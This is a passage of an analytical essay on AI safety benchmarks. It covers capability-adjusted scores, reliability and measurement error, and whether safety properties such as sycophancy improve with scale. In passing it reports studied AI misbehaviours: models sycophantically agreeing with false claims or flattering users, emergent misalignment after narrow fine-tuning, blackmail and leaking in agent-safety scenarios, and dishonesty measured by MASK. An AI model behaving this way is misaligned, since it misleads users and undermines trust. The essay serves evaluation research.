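3. Pair each safety half with a different capability half, fit a line for each pair, and subtract the predictions. Every model now has two adjusted scores.
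4. Correlate the two sets of adjusted scores across models. If the correlation is q, the estimated reliability at full length is 2q ÷ (1 + q).
5. Repeat this for many random splits and average the results.

Splitting the capability questions matters because if both halves used the same capability score, its errors would enter both sets of remainders and make them agree more. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.90 and reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.95, using the same score would raise the estimated reliability of the remainders from about 0.26 to 0.47.

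The split-half test needs each model's answers to individual questions, which Desai and colleagues have published for their 53 models. It also needs enough models, because repeating the random splits does not make a small sample larger. If the full remainder has a reliability of 0.72, the halves should correlate at about 0.57. With 26 independent models, the interval around that value is 0.22 to 0.79, which excludes zero. If the reliability is 0.47, the halves should correlate at about 0.31. The interval is then −0.10 to 0.63 for 26 models, which includes zero, and 0.04 to 0.54 for 53. A sample as small as the preprint's could therefore distinguish the more reliable remainder from noise, but not the less reliable one.

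Random halves from a single run share any problem that affected the whole run, such as a bad prompt or a faulty setting. Analysts can make the test stricter by taking the two halves from separate runs, or by putting different kinds of scenarios in each half, as in the comparison of blackmail with leaking. Agreement between the halves would still show only that the adjusted score is reliable, not that it measures safety.

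If the halves disagree, the analyst should not rank models by their adjusted scores. Adding questions can help show why they disagree. If the benchmark was too short, the halves will agree better as it grows. If they still disagree when measurement error is very small, models of equal capability probably differ very little on whatever the benchmark measures.

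## What does a capability-adjusted safety score mean?

Even a reliable capability-adjusted score can rank a less safe model above a safer one. Suppose model A acts safely in 80% of the hazardous situations on a benchmark and model B in 60%. Models as capable as A usually score 85%, and models as capable as B usually score 55%. A's adjusted score is therefore −5 and B's is +5. B ranks higher after adjustment, although it acts unsafely twice as often.

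Someone choosing a model to deploy should choose A, provided the benchmark resembles the intended work. A funder comparing the developers' safety methods could reasonably prefer B, because its developer gets better results than others at that level of capability. If B's advantage carried over to a model as capable as A, that model would score 90.

That projection assumes that a 5-point difference means the same at every score. But A fails a third more often than expected (20% against 15%), while B fails only a ninth less often (40% against 45%). If B's methods cut failures by a ninth in any model, a model as capable as A would score about 87 with them. Comparing relative failure rates instead of points can also change a ranking. A model that scores 99 where its capability predicts 98 has an adjusted score of only +1, well below B's +5, although it fails half as often as expected.

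### When capability is part of the property

If a model needs capability to recognise hazards, subtracting capability removes part of the safety that the benchmark measures. This is a case of overadjustment, which Schisterman, Cole and Platt (2009) define in *Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* as controlling for an intermediate variable, or a proxy for one, on the causal path from an exposure to an outcome.

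Suppose a safety team trains a model on accident reports, and the model's safety score rises by 12 points. The training also makes the model more knowledgeable, so its capability score rises by one unit, and each unit of capability adds 8 points to the safety score. After adjustment, the gain is 4 points. The adjustment removes the other 8 points, which are just as real, because the training produced them by raising capability.

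*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses causal diagrams to show which variables an analyst should control for. When the aim is to estimate the whole effect of a treatment, it classes a variable that carries part of the effect as a bad control, because holding that variable constant blocks that part. In the example, the 4 points show whether the training did more for safety than the capability gain alone would have done, which is what Ren and colleagues ask about differential progress. They do not measure how much safer the training made the model overall.

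Capability is a good control if it influenced which models received the training. If developers gave the accident-report training mainly to their most capable models, a plain comparison of trained and untrained models would count those models' existing head start as an effect of the training. Adjusting for capability as it was before the training removes the head start and keeps the training's full 12-point effect. Published capability scores are usually measured on finished models, so they combine the head start with whatever the training added.

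Adjusting for the capability of finished models can even make a harmless method look harmful. Suppose that safety training and better data each raise capability by one unit, and that better data also makes models 5 points safer in ways unrelated to capability. A model with safety training and ordinary data is then as capable as one with better data and no safety training. But the model with better data is 5 points safer, so safety training seems to lower safety by 5 points even though it didn't lower safety. Cinelli and colleagues include this pattern among their bad controls.

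### What the remainder measures

Psychologists have long argued about subtracting one trait from another, which they call partialling. *The Perils of Partialling* (Lynam, Hoyle and Newman, 2006) argues that its most important and least appreciated danger is that researchers no longer know what the remaining score represents. Unlike the original score, the remaining score has no set of questionnaire items that defines it.

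The amount of change depends on the correlation r between the two original scores. The correlation between a score and its own remainder is:

√(1 − r²)

The correlation between adjusted and original scores is 0.87 when r is 0.50 and 0.44 when r is 0.90. The paper gives 0.316 for the second case, which does not follow from its formula. With the rank correlations in the 2024 preprint, adjusted ranks would correlate with the original ones at 0.96 for CrowS-Pairs, 0.74 for sycophancy, 0.57 for ETHICS and 0.46 for QuALITY. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.46 would mean that about a third of model pairs change order, as A and B did.

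Lynam and colleagues illustrated the problem with tests of 696 prison inmates. A standard psychopathy checklist has two parts, one about callous and selfish traits and the other about an unstable, antisocial lifestyle. The researchers recorded how each part correlated with other personality measures, then removed from each part what it shared with the other and recorded the correlations again. The similarity between the patterns before and after this adjustment was 0.976 for the lifestyle part but only 0.201 for the callousness part. After the adjustment, callousness was associated with being less fearless, a link that did not appear in the original scores and contradicts many theories of psychopathy.

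Expertise does not seem to help much. *Perils of Partialing* (2026) tested how well clinical, social and personality psychologists could predict the correlations between such remainders and basic personality traits, using pairs such as anxiety and depression. The psychologists did poorly overall.

An adjusted ETHICS score therefore needs its own evidence that it measures something about morality, separate from the evidence for the original benchmark. Whether it does may depend on whether researchers subtract knowledge or mathematical ability. Adjusted scores are easier to interpret when the safety and capability measures are both reliable, each covers a single narrow trait, and the two correlate only moderately. Many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability, and some mix different kinds of question. Subtracting capability from accuracy on BBQ, for example, would remove much of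 what the disambiguated questions measure and leave more of what the ambiguous ones measure. That might make BBQ a better test of bias, but an analyst would have to check.

### Progress that every model shares

Adjusted scores always average zero in the sample used to fit the line. A regression line has the form a + b × capability, and the usual method picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared adjusted scores. If the adjusted scores averaged +3, raising a by 3 would make that sum smaller, so the line would not be the best fit. If a new safety method raised every model's score by 20 points, a refitted line would move up by 20 and every adjusted score would stay the same.

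The refitted line also absorbs progress that grows steadily with capability, because b changes too. The earlier example of five models, in which a new method makes every model act on every hazard it recognises, shows both effects. Here recognition serves as the capability score:

| Recognition | Safe conduct before | Safe conduct after | Adjusted score after, new line | Adjusted score after, old line |
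|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0 | +0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.43 |

No method that acts on willingness could do better than this one, yet every model has an adjusted score of zero on the new line. On a line fitted to the models before the change, the average adjusted score is +0.27, which equals the average gain in safe conduct.

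Progress 8, a measure of English secondary schools, has the same property. It compares pupils' exam results with those of similar pupils across the country. As EdCentral's *Progess 8 and Attainment 8* explains, the calculation uses each year's actual results, so no school can know its score on results day and the national average is always 0. The average would still be 0 if every school taught better next year.

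The obvious remedy is to fit the line to an earlier set of models and keep it fixed. Analysts would also have to freeze the formula for the capability score, since the preprint's scores are relative to the models in its sample. They could then report how far each new model lies above or below the old line.

A fixed line may not hold for new models, which are often more capable than any of the earlier models used to fit it. Suppose the earlier models had capability scores from 1 to 5 and the line rose from 50 to 90 over that range. The line predicts 110 for a new model with a capability of 7, so even a perfect score of 100 would give it an adjusted score of −10. A curve that flattens near 100 would avoid predicting impossible scores, but the earlier models provide little evidence about its shape at higher capabilities.

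The relationship may also change for reasons that nobody can identify. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, capability correlated negatively with avoiding blackmail or leaks among the original models (−0.44), but not among the 19 models added later (+0.07). A line fitted to the original models would predict a safety score roughly 11 points lower for each standard deviation of capability. If the true relationship among the new models is flat, a new model with capability one standard deviation above the old average would gain about 11 points from the adjustment. Those points could reflect real improvements in safety training, or the original correlation could have been partly luck. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from the audit's data.

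### Capability that the adjustment misses

An analyst can also subtract too little. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Hot weather raises both, and they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, only reduces it to 0.33. An analyst who relied on the ratings would wrongly conclude that ice cream sales predict deaths even among days with the same temperature.

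The same thing can happen with safety scores. Suppose a safety score and a task score each depend on capability and nothing else, apart from measurement error, and each has a reliability of 0.9. The available capability measure has a reliability of 0.8. With independent errors, the correlation between any two of these scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. That gives 0.90 between safety and task scores, and √0.72, or about 0.85, between each of them and the capability measure. After adjustment, the correlation between safety and task scores is:

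(0.90 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0.64

It should be zero, because nothing but capability connects the two scores. A researcher might take the 0.64 as proof that the benchmark measures a kind of safety that helps agents do their work. The error shrinks as the capability measure improves, but slowly:

| Reliability of the capability measure | Correlation left after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 |
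| 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

Testing more models makes the mistake more convincing. With 26 independent models, the approximate 95% interval around 0.64 runs from 0.33 to 0.83, and with 100 it runs from 0.51 to 0.75. Westfall and Yarkoni likewise found that false findings became more common as samples grew. They recommend statistical models that account for measurement error. Here, an analyst who knew the reliability could divide the 0.72 by 0.8, which gives 0.90, with nothing left over.

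That correction works only if the reliability figure accounts for all the error in the capability measure. The audit's high split-half reliabilities for MMLU and GPQA account only for error from the choice of questions. Both benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning with fixed questions, and neither tests planning or tool use. The same is true of all 12 capability benchmarks in the preprint. For a benchmark that tests agents, the correction should use the share of variation in the capability measure that reflects the skills an agent needs, which could be much lower. If knowledge tests correlated at only 0.60 with those skills, that share would be 0.36, and the adjustment in the example would lower the correlation only from 0.90 to 0.85.

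Some evidence suggests that skill at agent tasks is partly separate from general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to a large collection of benchmark results. The first component, general capability, accounted for about half of the variance. The second had positive weights for agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights for some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. If an agent-safety benchmark rewards this skill, subtracting general capability would leave Claude models with an advantage that looks like better safety training. But the second component was only borderline significant, so this bias is plausible but not established.

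The adjusted score could also still reflect ability if the capability score is partly a proxy for model size, as Kearns argues. The adjustment would then remove the effect of size but keep some of the effect of better training data.

Incomplete adjustment does not explain the audit's main results. After adjustment for the knowledge tests, no safety benchmark was clearly linked to success on customer-service tasks, so there is no sign that a skill those tests don't measure was raising both scores, although the intervals are wide. The strong adjusted correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test is also hard to explain by incomplete adjustment, because jailbreak resistance barely correlated with knowledge before the adjustment. A skill unrelated to knowledge could still be responsible for that correlation.

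Adding agent tasks to the capability score would reduce this problem, but this is difficult. Wang and colleagues tried a test of how well models call software functions, but its scores rewarded strict syntax. A broader capability score also increases the risk of over-adjustment, because it may include skills that help an agent notice danger. A single adjustment can have both faults if it removes the effect of hazard recognition from the safety score but leaves in the effect of skill with tools.

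### Reporting both scores

Most of these problems are reasons not to report an adjusted score by itself. Lynam and colleagues do not reject partialling, but they advise researchers to publish the original results beside the adjusted ones and to word any conclusions from the adjusted results as being about what remains after partialling. Wang and colleagues add that analysts should state what their capability measure leaves out.

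For models A and B, a full report would give the scores of 80 and 60, the predictions of 85 and 55, and the adjusted scores of −5 and +5. A's developer could then not present the 80 as the fruit of unusually good safety work, and B's developer could not use the +5 to sell the model that fails more often. Different readers would need different parts of the report:

| Question | Most useful figure |
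|---|---|
| Which model will fail less often in this job? | Raw score |
| Does a model have a dangerous level of knowledge? | Raw score |
| Does a developer do better than others at similar capability? | Adjusted score |
| Have models become safer than their capability alone would predict? | Adjusted score from a line fixed on earlier models |
| Did a particular safety method work? | Scores of the same model with and without the method |

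The fixed-model comparison described earlier evaluates a method without using a regression line. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applies it to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely. The paper compares each fine-tuned model with its own base model. It reports any loss of capability separately and flags losses above 5 percentage points, because a model that has become worse at recalling facts may give more bad answers without any change in its inclinations. It also compares models trained under similar conditions on different answers. The larger change in behaviour depended on the content of those answers, which loss of capability alone could not explain.

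Readers sometimes need separate capability and safety scores rather than one adjusted score. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish safety results from before and after they add safeguards. Its worked example uses separate, purely illustrative thresholds of 60% accuracy on questions about chemical weapons and 20% compliance with harmful requests. A model that answers chemical weapons questions accurately and complies with 15% of harmful requests may be more dangerous than one that answers them poorly and complies with 40%, and an adjusted compliance score would not show why.

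## Should safety research favour weakly correlated benchmarks?

Ren and colleagues also use their correlations to advise researchers on which problems to work on. Their "Bitter Lesson" argument is that if a benchmark measures a real safety property and scores on it rise with capability, future models will probably do better on it even if safety researchers ignore it. They conclude that safety researchers would achieve more by working on problems that persist or get worse as models improve. Their forum post adds that if AI systems come to automate AI research, safety research may get only a small share of compute, and using that share to make models smarter would be wasteful.

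Favouring weakly correlated benchmarks makes sense when capability gains will soon remove the problems that the other benchmarks measure. But a correlation does not show how much of a problem will remain. Suppose problem A causes 100 failures per thousand uses, and the next generation of models will cut that by 80% without any safety work. Problem B causes 5 failures per thousand, and capability gains will not change that. A will still cause 20 failures per thousand, four times as many as B. Researchers might still prefer to work on B because its failures do more damage or because nobody else is working on it, but they can't learn either from a correlation.

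### Has sycophancy followed the forecast?

The advice also assumes that today's correlations will hold for future models. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI and ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct from general capabilities in earlier models. ImageNet-A is a set of natural photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. Among the models they tested, scores on it had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary image-recognition accuracy. They saw a similar change in TruthfulQA and guessed that measures of sycophancy would follow.

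A correlation can change sign with scale. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that better reasoning was associated with lower truthfulness among base models below a critical scale, but with higher truthfulness above it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts early work in which Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. The sycophancy test in the 2024 preprint measures the same behaviour, and its capability correlation was −66.8%.

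By contrast, newer studies of questions with a provable answer mostly find that more capable models are less sycophantic. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements and asked 11 models to prove them. A response counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and offered a proof. GPT-5 did this in 28.5% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1%. Across the 11 models, sycophancy had a Pearson correlation of −0.68 with success on the original problems. If low sycophancy counts as safe, the published scores give a rank correlation of +0.74 between safety and mathematical ability, with an approximate interval of 0.22 to 0.93. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, which was fifth in ability but the most sycophantic, the rank correlation would be +0.92.

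*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) found a similar pattern on 42,000 factual questions. It measured how often 14 open models dropped a correct answer after the user suggested a wrong one. This rate correlated at −0.73 with accuracy. It improved most with model size between 1 and 10 billion parameters, then levelled off.

These results partly reflect the kind of test. A model needs mathematical skill to notice that a theorem is false. GPT-5 was sycophantic on 20.8% of the proof problems whose original version it could solve, and on 47.2% of those whose original version it could not. Capability helps a model resist a false claim, much as it helps a model recognise a hazard. It helps less when the user wants agreement on a matter of taste.

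Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured how often 106 models agreed with users about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Older models tended to agree more when the user ended with "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question, while newer ones tended to agree less. Within six model families, the correlation between release order and the effect of adding "right?" averaged −0.50. But 105 of the 106 models agreed more when the user claimed to have already chosen an option, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often after the user claimed to have decided.

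The trend with release order also disappeared when Parikh changed the neutral question to whether the user should go with the option. Newer models are usually more capable, so the study cannot separate the effect of capability from that of release date.

Other studies give mixed results:

- In *Beacon*, Pandey, Chopra and colleagues (2025) found that several components of sycophancy grew with model capacity across twelve models.
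- *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that o3 gave up correct answers under pressure more often than the older GPT-4.1 (18% against 13%), though GPT-4.1 agreed so readily from the start that it had little room to yield further.
- *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size, but only among a handful of small models that judge images.
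- In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model was the least sensitive to social cues, but models of 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely.

The guess about sycophancy therefore looks right for factual errors but unproven for flattery in general. The cleanest check would be to repeat the preprint's test on newer models, which none of these studies does. Greater ability has not reliably improved honesty, a related area. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation for Dutch government use, gave GPT-5 the highest factuality score (0.76) but the lowest honesty score (0.14), while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. Across all the models tested, however, factuality and honesty had a slight positive correlation.

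### Did capability do the work?

Even where newer models are less sycophantic, greater capability may not be the reason. Developers have known about sycophancy for years, and Parikh notes that one laboratory documented a change in its training objective after an incident with GPT-4o in April 2025. If sycophancy fell because people worked on it, the forecast that it would fall came true only because they ignored the advice to rely on scale to solve such problems.

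Parikh's tests of open models support this explanation. Four open training pipelines publish a checkpoint after each stage, and none of these checkpoints showed detectable resistance to "right?". Recent commercial models may resist it because of a training step that the open pipelines lack, although the tests cannot identify that step.

Petrov and colleagues also reduced sycophancy without building a more capable model. When they told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check whether a problem was correct before solving it, its sycophancy rate fell by 34.4 points. The model evidently had much of the ability it needed but did not use it unprompted.

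Sycophancy may also be more than one behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) studied 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every model after further training. A single correlation between capability and "sycophancy" could therefore combine a behaviour that is present in base models and affected by scale with one that appears later and depends on the training recipe.

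### Improvement that stops

A safety property can improve across every model tested so far and then get worse. In the earlier example of falling willingness, safe conduct rose over five models only because better recognition of hazards outweighed the fall. Here are the next three models if recognition reaches its maximum and willingness keeps falling at the same rate:

| Model | Recognition | Willingness | Safe conduct |
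|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Fifth | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Sixth | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Seventh | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eighth | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

After the fifth model, the capability correlation would be exactly 1, and the bitter lesson argument would imply that researchers should work on something else. The decline would appear only with the seventh model. A benchmark that measured willingness separately would have shown the problem from the second model onwards.

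Ren and colleagues anticipate part of this, writing that if dangerous edge cases persist as capability grows, then current alignment benchmarks do not capture them. In their forum post, they likewise concede that a highly correlated benchmark may fail to capture a property and how it might diverge from capability. This concession matters because the forecast holds only for benchmarks that "meaningfully" capture the property, and a correlation cannot show which ones do.

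Sycophancy is a mild real example. If developers trained their models on requests like Parikh's, a fixed test that ends in "right?" would make the problem look solved. Yet in each of Parikh's three wordings, nearly every model agreed more with a tentative "maybe?" than with "right?". In *Advanced AI sycophancy*, Goedecke suspects newer models are also learning subtler ways to flatter clever and anxious professionals. That is one commentator's impression, but a test built around obvious praise could not refute it.

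Sycophancy also varies by topic. Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). An average can look reassuring even when sycophancy is common on topics where users cannot easily check the advice.

### Low correlations from poor tests

Advice to prefer weakly correlated benchmarks has a further problem, because measurement error also produces weak correlations. If the errors in two scores are independent, then:

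observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of safety score × reliability of capability score)

Suppose a safety property has a true correlation of 0.90 with capability, and the capability score is perfectly reliable. This is what an analyst would observe, apart from sampling error:

| Reliability of the safety score | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 |
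| 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 |

At a reliability of 0.20, a benchmark that measures almost nothing except capability falls to the preprint's 40% threshold, and any further noise would put it in the "low" category. A designer could lower the correlation this far just by deleting questions. If such a benchmark had 900 questions and a reliability of 0.90, it would show a correlation of 0.85. Keeping only a random 25 of those questions would reduce the reliability to about 0.20 and the correlation to 0.40. The preprint's standard would therefore favour the shorter benchmark, even though it would be nearly useless.

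An analyst who knows a benchmark's reliability can divide the observed correlation by the square root of that reliability, which turns 0.40 back into 0.90. But with 26 models, the interval around an observed 0.40 runs from 0.00 to 0.69, and the same correction would widen it to between zero and about 1.5, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. The correction is too imprecise for a test this noisy, so the designer has to build a more reliable one.

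Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capabilities does not show that a benchmark is good. Noise in an unreliable benchmark pulls its correlation towards zero. This cannot explain all their low or negative correlations, because noise would weaken a strongly negative correlation such as sycophancy's. The warning applies most to benchmarks with correlations near zero, such as CrowS-Pairs.

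Researchers can check whether a benchmark agrees with others meant to test the same thing. Two tests that each have a reliability of 0.20 could correlate at no more than about 0.20. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often had near-zero or negative correlations with each other for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, whereas capability benchmarks with the same label correlated consistently.

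Wang and colleagues found that agent-safety benchmarks disagree too, and they cite a similar result by Miles Li and colleagues, which covered four benchmarks and 12 models. Sycophancy tests can also disagree. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that Gemini ranked most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly tests agreement with factual claims, and least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests excessive validation of the user. The four tests in syco-bench are also only weakly related.

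Weak agreement does not prove that the tests are noisy, since they may measure different things well. Desai and colleagues' analysis of individual answers suggests that this is part of the explanation. For two safety benchmarks with the same label, assuming separate abilities improved the prediction of unseen answers by 0.032 on average, compared with 0.012 for two capability benchmarks with the same label. If the disagreement were pure noise, that assumption would not improve prediction. Desai and colleagues do not treat low agreement as proof of poor construction, because safety concepts may have several dimensions. If they do, labels such as "bias" or "sycophancy" are too broad to tell a researcher choosing a benchmark which problem will persist.

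### What a strong negative correlation means

The biosecurity part of WMDP has a correlation of −87.5% with capability. Making a model more capable tends to lower its safety score, and a very weak model will get an excellent one. In that sense, Ren and colleagues are right to conclude that tests of hazardous knowledge are generally not prone to safetywashing. But the score is still strongly related to capability. The square of −0.875 is 0.77, so the capability ranking accounts for about 77% of the variance in the WMDP ranks, compared with 68% for ETHICS.

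The preprint sometimes treats negative correlations as low ones. It describes its tests of ethical propensities as having "low correlations", although the figure for sycophancy is −66.8%. Desai and colleagues instead judge whether two tests are distinct by the size of the correlation, whatever its sign. Before fitting a single shared ability, they reversed the answers on privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks, because more capable models did worse on them. When an unsafe-behaviour benchmark was then paired with a capability benchmark, assuming separate abilities improved prediction by only 0.016, almost as little as for two capability benchmarks.

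Averaging can hide such relationships. If one test correlates with capability at +0.80 and another at −0.80, and their scores are equally spread out, their average has zero correlation with capability. A developer could present the average as independent of capability even though both tests correlate strongly with it.

A negative correlation may also reflect a skill that the test is not meant to measure. A commenter on AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* raised this objection to the negative correlation between honesty and training compute on MASK, suggesting that more capable models may be better at playing whatever role the prompt implies. The correlation could reflect this skill as well as, or instead of, a growing inclination to deceive. The false statements could still do harm, but the explanation affects what researchers should try to change.

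The best defence of these benchmarks is that they identify problems that grow with capability. The sign of the correlation matters because a hazard that increases with capability deserves more attention than one that shrinks, even if both correlations are equally strong. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and half by 2025. Ren and colleagues are right to rank such problems ahead of ones that scale is already solving.

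Researchers who try to improve the score on a negatively correlated benchmark still need to control for capability, because they can mistake a capability loss for safety progress. Suppose a method for removing hazardous knowledge lowers a model's accuracy on WMDP from 70% to 60%, but also lowers its accuracy on ordinary science questions from 80% to 70%. The safety score has risen by 10 points, but the method may only have made the model less capable.

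### Thresholds and scores to improve

Much of the disagreement about correlated benchmarks disappears once it is clear what each benchmark is for. A diagnostic benchmark shows whether a model has reached a certain level, such as enough knowledge of virology to help an amateur. It can show this even if its scores correlate perfectly with capability, but it must be precise near the threshold. If the threshold is 60% and a model's true level is 55%, a 100-question test will wrongly place the model at or above the threshold about 18% of the time, and a 1,000-question test will do so less than 0.1% of the time.

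The correlation and the slope both matter much more for a hill-climbing benchmark, whose score researchers try to raise. If ordinary capability gains add 10 points a year, a safety method that adds 2 will be hard to notice in comparisons between successive models.

The same benchmark can be used both to measure a risk and to guide work on reducing it. WMDP can show how much hazardous knowledge a model has, and researchers can also use it to compare methods of removing that knowledge. Publishing a benchmark's results can lead developers to treat a measurement as a target. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, which ranks frontier models on a scale from 0 to 100 by averaging six tests, including MASK, MACHIAVELLI and a measure of overconfidence on difficult questions. A public ranking like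 this informs buyers, but it also gives developers a score to compete on.

### What recent reviews ask for

Recent reviews put much less weight on low correlations. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 benchmarks and made ten recommendations for covering more kinds of risk, estimating how likely and severe harm is, and connecting test scores to real outcomes. They found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

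One of their proposals adjusts a test result for how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They illustrate the formula with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused 95.1% of test requests involving hate and 84.8% of those involving sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, 0.14% of requests involved hate and 5.93% involved sexual content. By the formula, the model would answer about 7 hateful requests and 900 sexual ones in every 100,000 conversations, a roughly 130-fold difference. (The published table gives the equivalent of 120 per 100,000 for sexual content, which does not match its own inputs.) The calculation assumes that the model treats real requests like test requests, and it ignores severity. However, it estimates how often a failure would occur, which a capability correlation does not.

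Desai and colleagues ask designers to state exactly what concept a benchmark covers and to compare the benchmark with other tests. Wang and colleagues want a safety score to be reported with an explanation of what it measures, how it is calculated and which models it covers. Designers can meet both requests and still report capability correlations, as the preprint recommends. The requests conflict only with treating a low correlation as a goal, since a designer can reach that goal with a vague concept or a noisy test.

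Choosing problems by correlation also overlooks failures that no benchmark covers, because their correlation can't be measured, however much worse they get with scale. In their review, Yu and colleagues classified 170 of the 210 benchmarks as testing risks that researchers already understood, and only two as searching for entirely unforeseen ones. One of the rare exceptions they cite is the work of Perez and colleagues, who had language models write large numbers of new tests and so found the early evidence that sycophancy gets worse in larger models.
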